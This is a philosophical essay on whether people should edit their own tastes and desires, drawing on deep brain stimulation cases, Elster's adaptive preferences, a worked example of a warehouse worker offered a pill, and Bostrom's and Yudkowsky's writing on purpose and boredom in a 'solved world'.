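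The two philosophers disagree less than they seem to. Marina has decided what she wants to be like, whereas Elliott's accountant hasn't decided to become a man who loves his lawnmower. The running pill is much closer to Marina's case. Elliott could still object that her new personality comes from a drug, but it isn't clear why that should matter so much unless he also objects to confidence gained from years of therapy or from a promotion.

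Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope have a better objection to DeGrazia. Someone trying to find out which of her desires are authentic gets little help from being told that any desire she endorses after careful reflection is authentic, because she may be unsure whether to trust the self that is reflecting. Pugh and colleagues answer that she can compare her present judgment with values she has held for a long time, and ask whether the change makes sense to her. This helps Marina if she has wanted to be bolder for years. But as they admit, it gives no easy answer to someone with two coherent and opposed sets of values, because any value she could use to choose between them belongs to one of the sets.

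### The man who chose mania

A 62-year-old Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease had to make such a choice in practice. His doctor Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported that deep brain stimulation let him move about and largely look after himself, but also put him in a permanent manic state that medication couldn't control. With the stimulator off he was lucid, but so disabled that he would have to live in a nursing home. The doctors judged him mentally competent only when it was off, so they asked him to choose then. He chose to have it on, and went to live in a psychiatric hospital.

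The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer thinks the patient may have been unable to have autonomy and authenticity at the same time. He could make a competent decision only when the current was off, but he may have felt like himself only when it was on. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* warns that this is speculation, because it rests on Kraemer's interpretation, not on anything the patient said about himself. He may simply have preferred mania to being unable to move.

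Pugh and colleagues don't discuss him, but they point out that stimulation can change a person's traits without changing their values. They describe a 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who developed overwhelming sexual urges under stimulation and was dismayed by them once they passed. The urges weren't authentic, but he could still weigh them against the relief of his other symptoms and decide whether the treatment was worth it. If stimulation instead makes a patient apathetic, he may say he wants to continue because he no longer cares what it has done to him. Doctors should give that preference much less weight, because the treatment has altered the values he is using to judge it.

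By this reasoning, the Dutch patient's decision was his own, even if his mania wasn't, because he made it with the stimulator off, when the current wasn't affecting his values. If the doctors had asked him only when he was manic, they would have learned far less from his answer.

The running pill mostly changes something like a trait. The woman already thinks running is worth doing, and the pill makes her wants and feelings match that judgment. The table-leg pill would change what she values, so her later delight would be poor evidence that she was right to take it. Peer's exoself changes what he values every few decades.

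How an intervention works also matters. Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015), in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, point out that stimulation might work by changing a patient's desires, self-control or emotions, and that each would affect her autonomy differently. A pill that only strengthened the woman's self-control would get her to run without changing her tastes. It would raise few worries about authenticity, but she would still hate running.

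*Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* describes a study by De Haan and colleagues of people who received stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some felt it had made them more themselves, while others found particular changes in their behaviour alien. The man who came to love Johnny Cash was apparently comfortable with the change. So the method alone doesn't determine whether a new motive feels like one's own.

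### Would the same person still be there?

Some changes to a person's tastes might be so large that the person doesn't survive to benefit from them. Bricker came to this idea while trying to define prudence. Like Bykvist, he judges each life by the preferences the person would have while leading it. He holds that someone lives prudently if no other life open to them would have satisfied their preferences better.

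Bricker tests this on a would-be philosopher whose only job offer is in the Black Hills of Wyoming. The man loathes the countryside and could stay in New York and drive a taxi. But if he moved, he would soon prefer cattle to car horns and a rodeo to a symphony, and he would be far more satisfied than if he had stayed. Bricker thinks the man should move.

By the same definition, it seems, a person should take a complacency pill, which, like Forrester's desire machine, would leave them satisfied with whatever happened. To avoid this result, Bricker considers letting all the people someone might have become vote on each possible life, since most of them would despise the complacent one. But every foolish version of the person would then also have a say in how well the sensible one had lived, and Bricker calls these other selves "a pretty shabby lot".

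Instead, he doubts that the complacent person would be him. A sharp enough break in someone's preferences amounts to death, so taking the pill can be seen as suicide. The satisfaction that follows belongs to somebody else, so his definition now recommends the pill only if every other future is worse than not existing.

One objection is that people survive very large changes in what they care about, such as when they become parents. Bricker could reply that new parents keep most of their other concerns and that the change makes sense to them, whereas the pill replaces everything at once.

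But then much depends on how fast the change happens. Suppose someone took the complacency pill in tiny doses over thirty years, so that they never changed abruptly. On Bricker's account they would survive, and taking the pill this way would be prudent. Yet ending up pleased with everything seems no better when it happens slowly. If so, the main problem with the pill can't be its effect on identity.

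Bricker also suspects that survival comes in degrees. Suppose that satisfaction counts only in proportion to how far the person survives, and that the rest of someone's life would be worth 50 without the pill and 100 with it. The pill would then be worth taking only if more than half of the person survived. The running pill easily meets this condition, because it changes only one taste. Peer might meet it each time he changes vocation and still lose most of himself. If each change preserved 90% of him and the losses compounded, about 35% would be left after ten.

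Nobody knows how to measure such percentages. A rule like this would also, oddly, discount the benefits of recovering from a long depression if the recovery changed someone enough, though most people would say the patient was back to their old self.

### What people call the true self

People do seem reluctant to change some parts of themselves with drugs. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked young, healthy people which abilities and traits they would take a pill to improve. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to the self, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. But when an advertisement presented a drug as enabling people to be who they really were, instead of making them more than that, participants were as interested in changing fundamental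 traits as other ones.

This suggests that people want to stay true to themselves but are flexible about what that involves. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe proposed in 2014 that people take someone's true self to be whatever they judge good in that person. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated two of Newman and colleagues' experiments with 803 Americans. Participants imagined a stranger who had changed, for instance by starting or ceasing to mistreat people from ethnic minorities. Other changes were morally neutral, such as coming to prefer cats to dogs or baseball to football. Participants then said how much each change reflected the person's true self.

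| | Good change | Bad change | Neutral change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes attributed to the true self, out of four | 2.72 | 2.14 | 1.46 |
| How far the change reflects the true self, from 0 to 100 | 68.4 | 54.9 | 45.7 |
| How true the person now is to themselves, on a nine-point scale | 6.81 | 5.23 | 5.74 |

In the second experiment, the changes were political. Liberals rated the idea that a person's true self had emerged at 6.1 on average for liberal changes, such as going from sexist to egalitarian, and 4.9 for conservative ones, such as going from atheist to religious. Conservatives rated it 5.6 for the liberal changes and 6.6 for the conservative ones. Both groups read the same descriptions, so the difference must come from the readers.

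These results could undermine appeals to authenticity. Kate says that Peer has "prosthetic interests", but if she thought carpentry was the noblest calling, she might have said that the exoself had brought out the real Peer. She may be objecting that table legs aren't worth caring about. If so, someone who has already marked his life down for being pointless shouldn't mark it down again for being inauthentic. The same bias would make the running pill look like self-discovery and the table-leg pill look like brainwashing, even if both worked the same way.

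When a patient's values differ between two states of mind and nobody can tell which are authentic, Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill suggest favouring the set within the range most people find reasonable. Pugh and colleagues object that doctors could then impose their own idea of what is good for a patient and call it respect for her autonomy. If Newman and his colleagues are right, doctors may do this without noticing.

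But the experiments can't show that authenticity is an illusion, because they test how people apply the phrase "true self", and people could misapply it even if the true self is real. *The True Self. Critique, Nature, and Method* notes that calling the true self "radically subjective" might mean that it is arbitrary, that it rests on a groundless choice, or only that it depends on things like culture and biology. The last would hardly make it unreal. Some judgments about authenticity also don't follow the pattern. Beth's new industriousness is arguably an improvement, but Mele still expects readers to feel that it isn't hers. A philosopher who uses a desire's history to explain whether it is one's own doesn't need to mention a true self.

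The neutral changes are the most like the ordinary changes people choose to make to their tastes, and on two of the three measures participants connected them least with the true self. Participants may have thought such tastes too shallow for authenticity to matter much, which would be reassuring for anyone considering swapping one hobby for another. Or they may have thought that people pick up these tastes from those around them, since the researchers described the alternative, the "surface self", in those terms.

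Participants rated their own true selves as more morally good than the average person's, at 83 compared with 72 on a scale from 0 to 100. If people see their own tastes in a similar way, a woman who has taken the running pill and approves of the result may come to feel that she was a runner all along. She would probably say so sincerely, but if the pill had also made her admire table legs, she might say that she had always admired them too.

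## When is changing one's wants a form of resignation?

The running pill would help the woman do something she already had reason to do. People can also change their wants so that they stop minding what they can't have. Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher who had been a slave, advises readers of his *Handbook* to wish for events to happen as they do happen. Descartes's third maxim in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) was likewise to try to master himself rather than fortune, and to change his desires rather than the order of the world. He thought that, with enough practice, a sick man would no more long for health, or a prisoner for freedom, than people ordinarily long for wings.

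Neither Epictetus nor Descartes recommended idleness, although Epictetus's advice, taken literally, would produce someone like the patient in *The Desire Machine*, who wants whatever happens and stops trying to do anything. Epictetus told people to play their part in life well, like an actor who hasn't chosen the role, and Descartes applied his maxim to things that stayed out of reach after he had done his best. Descartes's condition is hard to check, because a prisoner who has stopped wanting freedom, for example, may never find out that the door is unlocked.

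Isaiah Berlin objected to treating this kind of self-mastery as freedom. In a passage that Elster quotes in *Sour Grapes* (1982), Berlin says that if freedom meant having one's desires satisfied, people could become freer by eliminating desires, and a ruler could free his subjects by conditioning them out of the desires he had decided not to satisfy. Elsewhere Berlin compares eliminating desires to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off.

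Berlin is right that a prisoner who becomes content is still locked in, but the prisoner may be better off. If he has no chance of getting out, longing to leave only makes him miserable, and a hedonist would say that losing that longing improves his life.

The philosopher Jon Elster thinks Berlin fails to distinguish between different ways of losing a desire. Someone conditioned by a ruler is not free, but someone who deliberately shapes her own wants to fit what she can get has a better claim to be. Elster also proposes that something a person wants to do and is free to do adds to her freedom if she is also free *not* to do it. The prisoner who has come to love his cell doesn't meet that condition, and he may love it because he has no alternative.

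### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are sour. La Fontaine's version, which Elster quotes in the *Sour grapes* chapter of his 1983 book, ends by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining. Elster calls what happens to the fox adaptive preference formation. Wanting many things one can't have is hard to live with, and a drive to escape the tension changes the person's wants without her noticing, or "behind my back", as Elster puts it. In character planning, by contrast, a person notices that she is frustrated, understands why, and acts on a second-order desire to change what she wants.

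Suppose a man fails to get a promotion. If he tells himself that his superiors fear his ability, he is probably misreading the situation through wishful thinking. If he decides that the top job wasn't worth having anyway, he has an adaptive preference. If he rearranges his life to enjoy the leisure that his lesser job allows, he is planning his character. According to Elster, adaptation usually makes people think worse of what they can't have, and it tends to make them meeker than their circumstances require. Planning is more about learning to appreciate what is available. For example, a husband in a less than perfect marriage is adapting if he dwells on the defects of the women who rejected him, and planning if he cultivates the good points of the one who accepted him.

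A self-edited taste is deliberate by definition, so it belongs with character planning, and one serious complaint about the fox doesn't apply to it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that adaptation undermines autonomy because its explanation is covert, meaning that it has to stay hidden for the adaptation to work. The fox couldn't go on thinking the grapes sour if he realised he thought so only because he couldn't reach them. The running pill is different, since the woman can know exactly why she loves running and love it just as much. Colburn even allows a person to choose a covert method openly, for instance by asking an expert in hidden persuasion to work on her.

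Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with preferences people form this way. It is certainly harder to object to a fox who stops liking grapes without coming to believe anything false about them.

Other worries about adaptation do carry over to deliberate edits. One is that the wish to edit may itself be sour grapes. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman who has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wants to be rid of such disobedient feelings. Perhaps she has this second-order desire only because her society offers so little to an independent woman. If she took a pill to make her love housework, she would be planning her character, but for a reason that had formed without her awareness.

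The philosopher David Zimmerman, whom Colburn cites, doubts that Elster can distinguish character planning from self-abnegation, in which someone with drastically limited options deliberately gets rid of the desires that make her unhappy. She isn't deceiving herself, and she may know better than anyone how few options she has. If her choice is troubling, it must be because of her circumstances or what she gives up.

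Elster suggests a way to detect adaptation when nobody can observe how a preference arose. When a person's options change, he says, she may become indifferent between options she used to rank, but her ranking shouldn't reverse. In one of his examples, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside, he might come to prefer being a guard even to being free. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still thought being a guard was worse than either, Elster would credit him with Stoic self-mastery.

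This test is too strict for deliberate edits. The woman wanted the running pill because it reverses her preference between a run and a morning in bed. But the test draws attention to how much an edit needs to change. Someone who can't become a teacher could learn to enjoy office work without coming to believe that teaching is worse.

### What contentment can show

Contented people don't always have enough. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon 2015) recounts the economist Amartya Sen's example from India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. Widows had higher rates of malnutrition and related illness than widowers, yet only 2.5% of the widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of the widowers. A government that distributed medical care according to people's complaints would have sent most of it to the men.

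Martha Nussbaum thinks how a preference formed matters less than what it is for. Adults who no longer hope to be the world's best opera singer or basketball player have adjusted to reality, often unconsciously, which is usually good. She also discusses educational videos that an Indian women's organisation made to show women what else they could do with their lives. If the videos had instead persuaded women to stay indoors all day, nobody would call the new preferences an improvement. Nussbaum considers a preference suspect when it is for something a person shouldn't prefer, such as living without health or self-respect.

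Elizabeth Barnes objects that this treats many disabled people unfairly. If Nussbaum's list of central goods includes physical health and bodily abilities, then a disabled woman who says she likes her life as it is seems to have the wrong preference, and others can dismiss what she says as a way of coping. The reasoning may also be circular. The list is supposed to reflect what people with reliable preferences value, but people can apparently show their preferences are reliable only by valuing what is on the list.

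Serene Khader, another philosopher, points out that the widows may have been rational. A mother who went hungry so that her children could eat might have cared more about them than about herself, or expected them to look after her when she was old. Under Khader's own test, roughly, a preference is a cause for concern if it conflicts with a basic level of human flourishing, if it formed in bad conditions, and if the person would probably give it up in better ones. This works well for the widows, since offering them food and medicine would show how firmly they held their preference. But the test could fail for someone who had taken a permanent pill to make herself like going hungry. She would keep the preference however much food anyone offered her, so we would have to ask what she would have wanted without the pill.

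Begon solves this by separating two things philosophers mean when they call a preference adaptive. They may mean that it is a poor guide to the person's interests, or to what others owe her. The hungry mother's preference could be an excellent guide to her interests, given her situation, and still give nobody a reason to send the medicine elsewhere. The same distinction applies to editing one's wants. A poor woman who took a pill that made her happy with very little might be better off, but she would be entitled to just as much help as before.

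Bruckner has also defended adaptive preferences more generally. He argues that many preferences philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are rational, and he distinguishes these by whether the person endorses them on reflection. That standard is sensible for someone who has come to terms with a modest career, but when applied to pills it has the same weakness as Frankfurt's account of autonomy.

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, goes further and argues that if typical adaptive preferences are bad, it can't be because they are adaptive. For example, two people might be content to live on a low wage in a damp flat, one because he grew up wanting nothing more and the other because he gave up wanting more after years of disappointment. If the damp harms the second person's health, it harms the first person's too. If only the second has lost a cherished ambition, that loss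 makes his case worse, and he could have suffered it without adapting. Adaptation is still useful as a warning. When people with few options say they are satisfied, it is worth finding out whether they would say so if they had more.

### A pill for a dull job

Suppose Tom packs boxes in a warehouse and finds the work very dull. He could take a pill that would make him love packing. Or he could try to change his working life by asking for more varied tasks, joining his colleagues to press for shorter shifts, or training for another job.

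If Tom really can't change anything, he has a strong case for taking the pill. Perhaps he is close to retirement, his family needs the money and he can't get another job. He has done his best, as Descartes required, and refusing the pill would only make his remaining years at work duller. It might be sad that he needs the pill, but that is a reason to object to the job rather than to his taking it.

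If he has some chance of changing things, he has to consider what the pill would stop him from attempting. Suppose he rates his working life at 3 out of 10 now. A better job would be a 10, and packing boxes would be a 7 if he took the pill. Trying to get the better job would mean two more unhappy years, which we can count as a loss of 1 point. If he can still take the pill should he fail, success is worth 9 and failure is worth 6. When his chance of success is *p*, trying first is worth:

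9*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + 3*p*

This is more than 7 if *p* is greater than one in three. So he should try first if he has a reasonable chance of succeeding, and keep the pill in case he fails.

The calculation changes if the pill is available only today. Failure would then leave Tom at 3, so trying would be worth 9*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 6*p*, and he would need a better than two-in-three chance of success. Setting a deadline therefore doubles the chance of success he needs to justify holding out.

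If a pill raised packing to a 9 or more, taking it would beat trying for the better job, whatever Tom's chances of getting that job. Someone who thinks he should still try must believe that these ratings leave something out, such as what he would learn or achieve in the better job.

It also matters who offers him the pill. A doctor with no stake in the warehouse might recommend it for his sake, but his employer would gain from it, because people who love a job will often do it for less money and are less likely to leave. The firm would then have less reason to improve the work. Even if the employer is honest about the pill and lets him refuse, he may worry that refusing will make him seem difficult. His decision also affects his colleagues. If most of them take the pill, anyone who still wants shorter shifts will have fewer people to campaign with, and may end up taking it because there is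 nothing else left to try.

None of this makes the pill less pleasant for Tom, and it might still be his best option. But Begon's distinction suggests that his delight in packing would not determine what the firm owes him. If his wages were unfairly low before he took the pill, they would remain so even though he no longer minded.

An antidote might be a poor safeguard for Tom, because once he loves packing boxes he will have no wish to take it, even if a good job comes up across the road. It would be safer if the pill wore off after a year unless he took another. He could then decide in the same frame of mind as when he first chose, while remembering what the year was like. The Dutch patient had a similar opportunity when his doctors switched off his stimulator before asking him whether he wanted it on.

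Elster uses reversibility differently, to tell learning from adaptation. Suppose a farm labourer moves to the city, comes to prefer it, and then has to go back. If he still prefers the city, he has probably learned something about it. If he goes straight back to preferring the countryside, he had probably just adapted to wherever he was living. Likewise, if Tom still sees something to enjoy in packing after the pill wears off, he has learned something about the work. If he finds it as dull as before, he learned nothing about packing, though he still had a much better year.

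### Losing the motive to act

Tom's boredom is unpleasant, but it also gives him a reason to look for something better and the energy to do it. An edit that removes the boredom can remove both. He then loses some of his agency, meaning his capacity to act on his own reasons and change his situation. He won't feel this loss, because he will no longer want to do the things he has stopped trying to do.

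Elster describes a finding from *The American Soldier*, a large study of US troops in the Second World War. Soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the branches where promotion was more common. The sociologist Robert Merton thought frequent promotions had given soldiers excessive hopes. Elster suggests that men may instead have stopped wanting promotion where it was rare, and started wanting it again where it became common. The finding fits both explanations, and on either one the more contented soldiers had worse prospects.

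Elster asks us to suppose that people in pre-industrial Britain were fairly content, and that the Industrial Revolution made them richer but raised their hopes even faster. They would then have been more frustrated than before, although they wouldn't have wanted to go back. If we only add up satisfaction, we have to say it would have been better if the Industrial Revolution had never happened, which Elster finds unacceptable. He thinks a large gain in autonomy can outweigh a small loss of welfare, and that a theory must be a bad one if it implies we should solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

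A utilitarian can reply that people who want more are likely to work and campaign for it, so some frustration now may lead to much greater satisfaction later. Elster says his argument doesn't depend on frustration being useful. But if the new wants could never be satisfied, his conclusion is much less obvious, because it is unclear why people should be glad to have them.

A person considering an edit needs to know how much it would stop them from noticing what is bad for them. Tom could love fitting awkward objects into boxes and still object to the dust in the air, because he would still know that it damages his lungs. A cruder pill might make him love everything about the warehouse, including the dust. He would then be in a small version of the desire machine, happily breathing in something that will make him ill. Even a pill that only made him love packing would carry some risk, since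 people who love their work may put up with conditions that would make others quit.

The running pill carries less of this risk. The woman's dislike of running was stopping her from doing what she had decided to do, and it wasn't prompting her to change anything that needed changing, so losing it increases her agency. The same would be true of a campaigner who hated public speaking and took a pill to enjoy it. The risk depends on whether the feeling that is removed was helping the person to act or getting in the way.

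Elster also thinks a perfect match between wants and circumstances would be a mistake even for someone who cared only about happiness. He quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that going without some of the things one wants is an indispensable part of happiness, and concludes that character planners should leave themselves wanting slightly more than they have. This is a psychological claim, and he gives little evidence for it. If he is right, a pill that made Tom enjoy packing and want to improve at it would be better for him than one that left him with nothing to want.

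### Editing other people for their own good

So far Tom has made the decision himself. Arneson's pill replaces a person's attachments with a taste for television, and he raises the possibility of slipping it into a friend's coffee. The friend would be horrified if he knew beforehand, but quite content afterward.

On some theories this would be doing him a favour. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke examines preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that satisfies people's preferences most overall. She argues that the right way to do this is sometimes to change what another person prefers. In one of her examples, a teenage daughter longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve, so her parents should try to interest her in something else, perhaps painting, sport or punk. In another, a couple can afford only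 one honeymoon, and he wants the sea while she wants the mountains. A friend who wants both to be satisfied should try to bring their wishes together.

These examples are persuasive partly because of the methods we imagine. The daughter can try painting and hate it, and the couple can ignore their friend's advice. Far fewer people would approve if the parents produced the same change of preference by putting a pill in her breakfast.

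One objection is that the daughter doesn't want anyone to tamper with her ambitions. Zinke replies that a preference utilitarian could change that second-order preference first, and any higher-order preference before that. Changing her ambitions would then frustrate no wish to be left alone. This defence of preference utilitarianism is consistent, but it counts only the preferences that survive. If erased desires can still count, as they plausibly do for Arneson's love of Sam, removing a person's objection doesn't answer it.

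Zinke doesn't think people should adjust all their preferences to fit the world. She imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that, like the desire machine, makes people want whatever is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, everyone will passionately want it to be even. Preference utilitarianism implies that people should plug themselves in and are obliged to plug in everybody else. To avoid this, Zinke suggests a rule much like Descartes's: satisfy the preferences people already have, and change them only if satisfying them is impossible. She then argues that a preference utilitarian can't justify the rule. If satisfaction is all that matters, existing preferences matter no more than new ones, and the natural reasons for favouring them appeal to autonomy or identity instead.

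The reactive view would explain why existing desires come first, since it counts only those, but it gives no value to the daughter's new love of painting in itself. The proactive view counts that love but gives no priority to her dream of singing. The rule seems to combine the reactive view's priority for existing desires with the proactive view's recognition of new ones.

The coffee case also differs from self-editing because a person deciding whether to change her own tastes has at least some idea of which ones she would hate to lose, while a friend has to guess. If the pill guarantees gratitude, the friend has no need to ask her.

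It isn't always wrong to shape someone's tastes without asking. Few people object when parents shape a toddler's tastes by giving the child a taste of the same vegetable every day. The child has few settled tastes to lose, has to eat something anyway, and can still spit the vegetable out. Arneson's friend, however, has a marriage and a career, and he can't refuse the pill because he doesn't know he is taking it.

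Changing another person's wants, even with good intentions, involves a great deal of power over them. Elster quotes the sociologist Steven Lukes, who suggests that the supreme exercise of power is to get people to have the desires one wants them to have. Elster doubts that rulers can do this on purpose. He follows the historian Paul Veyne, who argued that rulers' behaviour may lead their subjects to revere them, but only if the rulers aren't trying to be revered. On Elster's account, the subjects resign themselves because they couldn't bear constant frustration, and the benefit to their rulers doesn't explain their resignation.

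That may be true of kings and emperors who could use only ceremonies and speeches. A ruler or employer with a pill that changed people's wants wouldn't have to wait for them to resign themselves.

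## Would edited tastes give purpose to people with nothing they need to do?

Tom's boredom in the warehouse was useful because he might have found a better job. It would be less useful if machines did every job better than any person could. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a future in which people have built superintelligent machines safely and used them well. Nobody then needs to do anything for a practical purpose. Bostrom calls this condition "post-instrumental" and a world in this condition a "solved world".

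People in a solved world could still want more than they have. Bostrom says in Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024) that two billionaires can't both own the world's biggest yacht. But neither could get a bigger one by working harder, because machines would do the work better and more cheaply.

People could also reshape themselves. Bostrom calls a world "plastic" when human nature is as easy to alter as everything else. According to *New Book Summary*, he calls the power to modify oneself and one's inner states "autopotency". Peer has a good deal of it, though he lets his exoself exercise it for him.

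In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains Bostrom's distinction between two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines take people's jobs. Bostrom thinks people could cope by developing a culture of leisure, with more time for hobbies, art, conversation and nature. In deep redundancy, people don't need to make an effort even on their own behalf. Tiny robots could condition someone's body while she slept, and machines could write new knowledge into her brain without her having to study.

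Deep redundancy would remove the woman's reason to run, just as a tablet that protected her heart would. The running pill would then offer her much the same as the table-leg pill.

### Feeling bored and being boring

An edit could stop people from feeling bored. As Philosophy Now points out, many people enjoy repetitive hobbies such as jigsaw puzzles, and one person may be bored in a waiting room where another daydreams happily. Boredom therefore depends partly on the person, and someone with autopotency could change that part. An edit could also remove sadness about being redundant. A reader commenting on an online *Book review* of *Deep Utopia* finds it implausible that people would mope about having no philosophical breakthroughs left to make when they could engineer the sadness away.

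But a life might be boring even if the person living it never felt bored. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a passage in which Bostrom asks how "objectively boring" life would be for people who could no longer grow or develop. He thinks it needn't be monotonous and could be like a kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns from the same rules.

Bostrom also suggests that repetition uses up some kinds of value but not others. A reader might exhaust what is interesting in Shakespeare after a few decades of study. The enjoyment of a cup of tea renews itself, so a cup may be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier. Someone who ran out of interesting art could adjust their idea of what is interesting and start noticing finer differences. This would certainly make them interested again, but it is less clear that it would make the art itself more interesting.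 Someone who thinks a life can be objectively boring would probably say it wouldn't.

Bernard Williams argued that immortality would become tedious. His example, from a play by Karel Čapek, is Elina Makropulos, who stopped ageing at 42 and chooses to die at 342. Post45's *Bored As Hell* explains that the argument assumes an immortal's character and goals stay the same, so she eventually achieves everything she wants. Peer avoids this by acquiring new goals every few decades. But if he becomes a series of different people, as Farnell suggests, no single person has escaped Elina's problem.

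### Which purposes could an edit supply?

Bostrom adds the good things in a solved world one at a time, beginning with pleasure. He thinks people dismiss pleasure too quickly because they picture an addict on a filthy mattress. An edit alone could supply pleasure. He then adds what he calls experience texture, the content that comes with a pleasure, such as the beauty of a piece of music or the understanding of a truth. An edit could give someone a better ear, but she would also need music worth hearing.

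Bostrom then adds artificial purposes. A golfer adopts the arbitrary goal of getting a ball into eighteen holes, and the goal includes using only a club. In a solved world, people would have to build similar restrictions into their goals, because otherwise a machine could achieve them. An edited taste could supply an artificial purpose by itself if it included the right restriction. If Peer only wanted 200,000 table legs to exist, a program could presumably produce the remaining 37,671 at once, so he has to want to make them himself.

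Some people will feel that such purposes are fake, and Bostrom suggests that people could give one another more natural ones. Suppose Ada cares about Ben's wishes, and Ben wants Ada herself to climb a mountain. She then has something to do that no machine can do for her. Editing Ada's tastes alone couldn't create this purpose, because it depends on what Ben wants, but editing Ben's tastes could if Ada already cared about his wishes.

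The reviewer on Astral Codex Ten finds this kind of arrangement a little gimmicky. If Ben acquired the wish only to give Ada something to do, and could drop it just as easily, she might reasonably ask him to drop it. Long-standing relationships are a more convincing source of purpose. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom says that if a robot secretly replaced a parent, something of value would be lost even if the robot were better at the job and nobody noticed. Similarly, a family can't keep up its traditions by having robots perform the rituals. A pill might make a father care more about his daughter or his grandparents' customs, but only if he already had a daughter and customs to care about.

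Bostrom also expects people to notice "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He thinks urgent needs now hide these values, as sunlight hides the stars during the day. An edit could help by making people more responsive to reasons they already have, as Kahane hoped mood pills might.

Hammerton admires much of this but thinks Bostrom leaves the hardest questions open. On Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces something of value, which nobody could do if all human effort were redundant. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good wouldn't be enough, and develops a theory of meaning on which it could be. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend this theory against its rivals. Bostrom also suggests that immense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of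 meaning, but doesn't explain how to weigh them against meaning.

That second criticism matters a great deal for self-edited tastes, because an edit can make an activity as enjoyable as anyone likes without making its results more valuable. Judging whether this is a good life therefore requires the comparison that Hammerton says is missing.

Hammerton also thinks many readers will wonder why they should care about such a remote problem. Bostrom answers this early in the book by comparing his imagined world to a particle accelerator, whose extreme conditions reveal what things are made of. But according to Hammerton, Bostrom never returns to the point or shows what the thought experiment has revealed. Arena Magazine's reviewer objects that people who lived to see such a world would want to change, and would not keep the desires they have now. If so, we learn little about what would satisfy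 them by asking what would satisfy people like us.

The reviewer on Astral Codex Ten doubts that sport would still give people purpose. Suppose scientists could calculate from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she could lift in two years. A competition between the most gifted lifters would then show only who had followed the training plan most closely. An edit could make someone love lifting anyway, but it couldn't restore suspense about the result unless it also made her forget the forecast.

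The reviewer prefers the idea, which Bostrom mentions only in passing, of having zones where the machines won't help, so that climbers could again die from a fall. But it isn't obvious whether the machines should rescue a climber who falls into a crevasse and then decides she wants help.

### What does the next table leg teach?

Yudkowsky thinks people can do better than Peer without inventing dangers. In *Complex Novelty* he argues that the enjoyment worth having comes from learning. A person solving a Rubik's Cube for the first time discovers general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest almost undisturbed. They may still enjoy a second cube, but they will learn less from it, even if it is larger. Learning uses up this kind of fun, and by the 162,329th table leg none is left. Yudkowsky thinks a mind that changes so little is hardly experiencing time.

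This seems to imply that clever people will run out of fun first. Yudkowsky jokes that Peer could solve his problem by becoming too stupid to learn from one table leg how to make the next. His serious answer is that the interesting problems lie between the trivial and the impossible, and that as a mind grows, some problems become too easy but others come within reach. Someone who has solved a Rubik's Cube will find it easier to invent group theory, whereas a chimpanzee can't learn anything deep from the cube.

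He finds some mathematical support in the busy beaver numbers. Each is the largest number of steps that a very simple kind of computer, with a given number of internal states, can run before stopping. The first five are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, and no single procedure can calculate all of them. This suggests that larger machines keep behaving in new ways that nobody could have predicted from the smaller ones.

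Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive, which seems right. Novelty alone is easy to find. One commenter points out that an immortal could spend a year contemplating the number 1, then a year on the number 2, and so on. Yudkowsky needs an endless supply of *deep* discoveries, and even he can imagine someone not wanting to study slightly larger machines until the end of time. Even an endless supply would show only that Peer has alternatives to table legs, not that he would be better off with them.

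Peer could reply that he isn't bored. This wouldn't reassure Yudkowsky (2009), who in *In Praise of Boredom* lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities he would least like the future to lose. He thinks people shouldn't get bored with breathing, because everything else depends on it, or with thinking, because there are endless different things to think about. But they should get bored with activities between these extremes, such as playing the same level of a video game for ever, and changing the colour of the pixels shouldn't be enough to keep them interested.

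Yudkowsky thinks a rational being need not value novelty for its own sake. He imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would look for better methods until searching was no longer worthwhile, then repeat the best one it had found. Humans probably evolved boredom because exploring was useful, but they now want new experiences for their own sake.

### Is repetition bad for Peer?

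This concession weakens the case against Peer. If novelty matters because people want it, then on a desire theory repetition is bad for people who want novelty. Peer doesn't seem to want it when he is at the lathe. Yudkowsky has a good reason not to become like Peer, just as Arneson had a good reason to refuse the television pill, but Yudkowsky hasn't shown that Peer's life is bad for Peer. To show that, he would have to argue that learning is good for people whether or not they want it, as some objective-list theorists believe.

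It isn't clear that everyone values novelty as much as Yudkowsky does. The first commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* asks whether its idea of boredom is human or just Yudkowsky's, since plenty of people are happy to keep succeeding in the same way for years. Another replies that these people's lives probably vary more than they appear to, and that the same people would find a video game's sameness unbearable. Both could be right, because people may need some variety without needing to learn much from it.

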